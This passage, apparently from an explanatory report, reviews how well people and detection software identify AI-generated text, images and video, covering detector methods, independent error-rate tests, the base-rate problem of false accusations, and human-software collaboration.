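Training could help people catch more fakes just by making them answer "AI" more often. Tests with pairs can rule this out because each pair contains exactly one AI item, so extra suspicion doesn't help people choose between the two. After the specific lesson on StyleGAN3, accuracy on pairs rose from 66.5% to 89.2%, equivalent to a rise in d′ from about 0.6 to 1.75. The Czech experiment also used pairs, and its results correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without.

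After the general lesson, however, people tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5, StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 mistook more real photographs for fakes. Mostly for this reason, the Stable Diffusion 3.5 group did worse than before on single faces, though about as well on pairs. The specific lesson did not significantly increase this mistake for any generator. The general lesson may have caused more false alarms because it covered more flaws, some of which, such as a blurred background, also appear in ordinary photographs.

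In the first video collection, people missed 49% of the deepfakes the first time and 39% the second, and both times they mistook about 25% of the real videos for fakes. Hashmi and colleagues caution that these rates can't show whether people got better at telling fakes from real videos or became readier to answer "fake". Signal detection theory can separate the two if its assumptions hold. By that calculation, people got better at telling them apart (d′ rose from about 0.72 to 0.95) and became less biased towards answering "real" (from 0.33 to 0.19), but only on videos whose answers they had already seen.

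Other training has had little effect. In a study by Bray and colleagues, cited by Guo and colleagues, people learned about visible flaws in fake faces but barely improved. In research by Somoray and Miller, cited by Soprano and colleagues, teaching people strategies for detecting deepfakes brought small gains at best. Clark and colleagues tested three kinds of short instruction about AI text in 2021, and only the one with several explained examples helped significantly, according to Milička and colleagues.

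Advice alone may not be enough because people also need to know what genuine material looks like. Someone who has learned that AI faces can have mismatched earrings may not know how different matching earrings can look in a real photograph. Practice with feedback teaches people about both genuine and AI-generated material, which may be why it worked better than advice in the face and text experiments.

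### How detection software works

The two main kinds of text detector are trained classifiers and programs that measure how predictable a text is. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, describe how they built a set of trained classifiers:

1. They collected human-written abstracts from before ChatGPT and had AI models rewrite them.
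2. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 3,164 originals and one rewrite of each, all labelled as human or AI. Training adjusted the model until its scores separated the two groups.
3. They ran the classifier on 30,925 other human abstracts and set the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of them.
4. They tested the classifier on 791 further abstracts and their rewrites.

Nobody has to tell a classifier which words or patterns to look for, because training finds whatever separates the examples. A predictability-based detector doesn't need labelled examples at all. It uses a language model to estimate, at each point in a text, how likely each possible next word is. It then measures how surprising the actual words are on average:

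perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word | preceding words))

Perplexity measures how surprising a text's words are to a language model. If the model gave each word a 1 in 20 chance of coming next, the perplexity would be 20. AI text usually scores lower than human text because models tend to choose likely words. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the detector GPTZero combines perplexity with a measure of how much the surprise varies across the text. Pangram, another detector, is a trained classifier that doesn't use perplexity.

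Human writing can be predictable too. Detectors flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated in 2023 (Creo and Ranganath, 2026, *Show, Don't TELL*), probably because language models have seen it so often in training that they can predict almost every word. The accuracy of these detectors can also depend heavily on the language of the text. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, caught only 15% of AI texts in languages other than English.

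Trained classifiers can fail when a new AI model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on output from older OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models, then tested each on rewrites by the same company's next model. The classifiers caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 new models, but only 27% of those from GPT-5 and 4% of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those two models also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary.

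Combining many detectors can produce more false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one classifier for each of 23 AI models and flagged an abstract if any classifier judged it to be AI-written. This caught nearly all the AI rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

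### Error rates in independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on reviews, news, fiction and other everyday writing. Epoch AI tested detector versions available in June 2026 on texts from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used research abstracts, which Gemini 3 Flash either polished or wrote from the full article. The table gives results for Pangram and GPTZero, using human texts from before ChatGPT.

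| Type of text | Pangram: human texts flagged | Pangram: AI texts missed | GPTZero: human texts flagged | GPTZero: AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, about 80 words (Jabarian and Imas) | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 2.4% | 0.5–5% |
| Novel excerpts, about 1,000 words (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0–3.2% |
| Passages of about 500 words, simple prompt (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
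| The same, imitating an author's style (Epoch AI) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| New abstracts based on articles from 2013–15 (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | 2.6% | 0% | 15.7% |
| Polished abstracts from 2013–15 (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | 35.6% | 0% | 62.4% |
| Abstracts rewritten from key points (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 0.02% | 6.5–79.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPTZero made more mistakes on the short reviews than on the long excerpts, but length made little difference for Pangram. On passages under 50 words, only Pangram was consistently accurate. The 2025 figures may overstate both programs' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each program and genre using the same texts they then tested, which a user checking a new text cannot do.

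Detection depends more on how much human work is in a text than on its length. Both programs caught most of the text a model had written but missed many of the abstracts it had only polished. Deliberate rewriting can also help text evade detection.

The polished abstracts count as "missed" only if polishing with AI counts as AI writing. If a university allows it, Pangram's 64.4% detection rate is its rate of false accusations. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) examined this problem by recording every edit and AI prompt while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts. One definition of AI text is based on the share of words that came from a model, and another covers only sentences whose prompts broke a policy. Detectors often did well under some definitions and badly under others.

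Many other detectors are far worse than Pangram and GPTZero. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a 2026 test in which some tools recognised every human text and others recognised none. A detector with a good overall score can also miss most AI texts when it is set to flag very few human ones. In Creo and Ranganath's comparison of 16 detectors, MAGE gave a random AI text a higher score than a random human text 91% of the time, but it caught just 4.2% of AI texts when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of human texts.

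General-purpose AI models can now match specialised software on English prose. *Frontier models need only one text*, which has a co-author from the maker of the specialised detector Pangram, found that Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram none. When a person supplied the ideas but AI wrote or edited the prose, the best models recognised the AI prose only about 80% of the time. They could also judge whether the ideas came from a person or AI, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right roughly 90% of the time.

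Software can outperform people on video as well. Hashmi and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors correctly classified 87.5% to 97.5% of the videos from their first collection. Guo and colleagues warn that image detectors often do worse on pictures from a new generator or pictures that a platform has compressed.

### Why a flag is not proof

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if most of the texts it checks are human. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-made and a detector catches 90% of them:

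| | 1% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Human texts flagged | 9 | 90 |
| Correct flags | 90 of 99 (91%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |

Both detectors catch the same number of AI texts, but half the writers flagged by the second one are innocent. The calculation can also start from the odds that a text is AI-made:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

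Here the odds that a text is AI-made are 1 to 9 before checking. A flag from the first detector raises them to 10 to 1, but a flag from the second raises them only to 1 to 1. If just ten of the 1,000 texts were AI-made, even the first detector's flags would be wrong slightly more often than right.

The second detector could still estimate the overall share of AI texts accurately. It flags 18% of all texts, and the correction used earlier for web pages gives (18 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 10%, which is the true share. The correction works because it needs only the average error rates, but it can't identify which 90 of the 180 flagged texts are human.

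The best detectors have much lower false positive rates than either of these. Nakajima and Mizuno measured a rate of 0.02% for Pangram, which would give a less than one in five chance of at least one false flag in 900 human texts. The rate for a particular writer may be higher. Epoch AI found no false positives for Pangram in 495 passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. In the same test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction but only 1% of the blog posts and scientific writing. Nakajima and Mizuno also cite evidence that detectors flag non-native English speakers more often.

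The false positive rate also depends on how people read the result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" verdicts and low-confidence results as AI use raised the false positive rate about tenfold. Repeated checks add to the risk. A student who submits 50 essays to a detector with a 1% false positive rate has about a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

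Some institutions already act on these scores. In 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. If the false positive rate was 0.02%, probably none of those rejections was a false alarm, but at 1%, up to ten could have been.

Even a correct flag doesn't show how the writer used AI, so it doesn't show that they did anything wrong. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and disclosed AI use, and asking authors to explain their work. A second detector is a weaker check, because detectors can disagree, as GPTZero and Pangram did in the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues.

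### People and software together

People and software make different mistakes, so combining their judgments in the right way could give better results than either alone. In an experiment by Groh and colleagues, people judged whether a video was a deepfake, saw the prediction of a model that was right 78% of the time, and could then change their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from this and other experiments and found that combining the person's and the model's independent answers was more accurate than letting people revise theirs after seeing the model's advice.

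People sometimes reject correct advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with the help of a model that was right about 90% of the time. They were right only 76% of the time and would have done better by always following the model. The study cites a meta-analysis in which working with AI tended to improve results on tasks where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone was better.

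People also accept bad advice. In an experiment on difficult general questions, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, accuracy did not rise significantly, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

If these results apply to AI detection, human reviewers might make a good detector less accurate on plain AI text. eSchool News (2025) reports that Pangram outperformed each of the five selected readers in the article test described earlier, although the readers' majority vote was almost perfect. People can add more when they have information the software lacks, such as how a student usually writes. Chen and Goh cite research in which people outperformed detection models on videos of celebrities.

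Software could also show its evidence for people to judge. Creo and Ranganath's detector, TELL, marks suspicious passages and explains why it marked each one. In one example, it flagged a text for describing a system with two servers and then calling one of them the client. A professor can check whether the text contains that contradiction, but people also contradict themselves, so it doesn't prove that AI wrote the text.

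An explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes concluded that a text must be human because it contained a date from before modern AI models existed. When it used this reasoning on AI prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.
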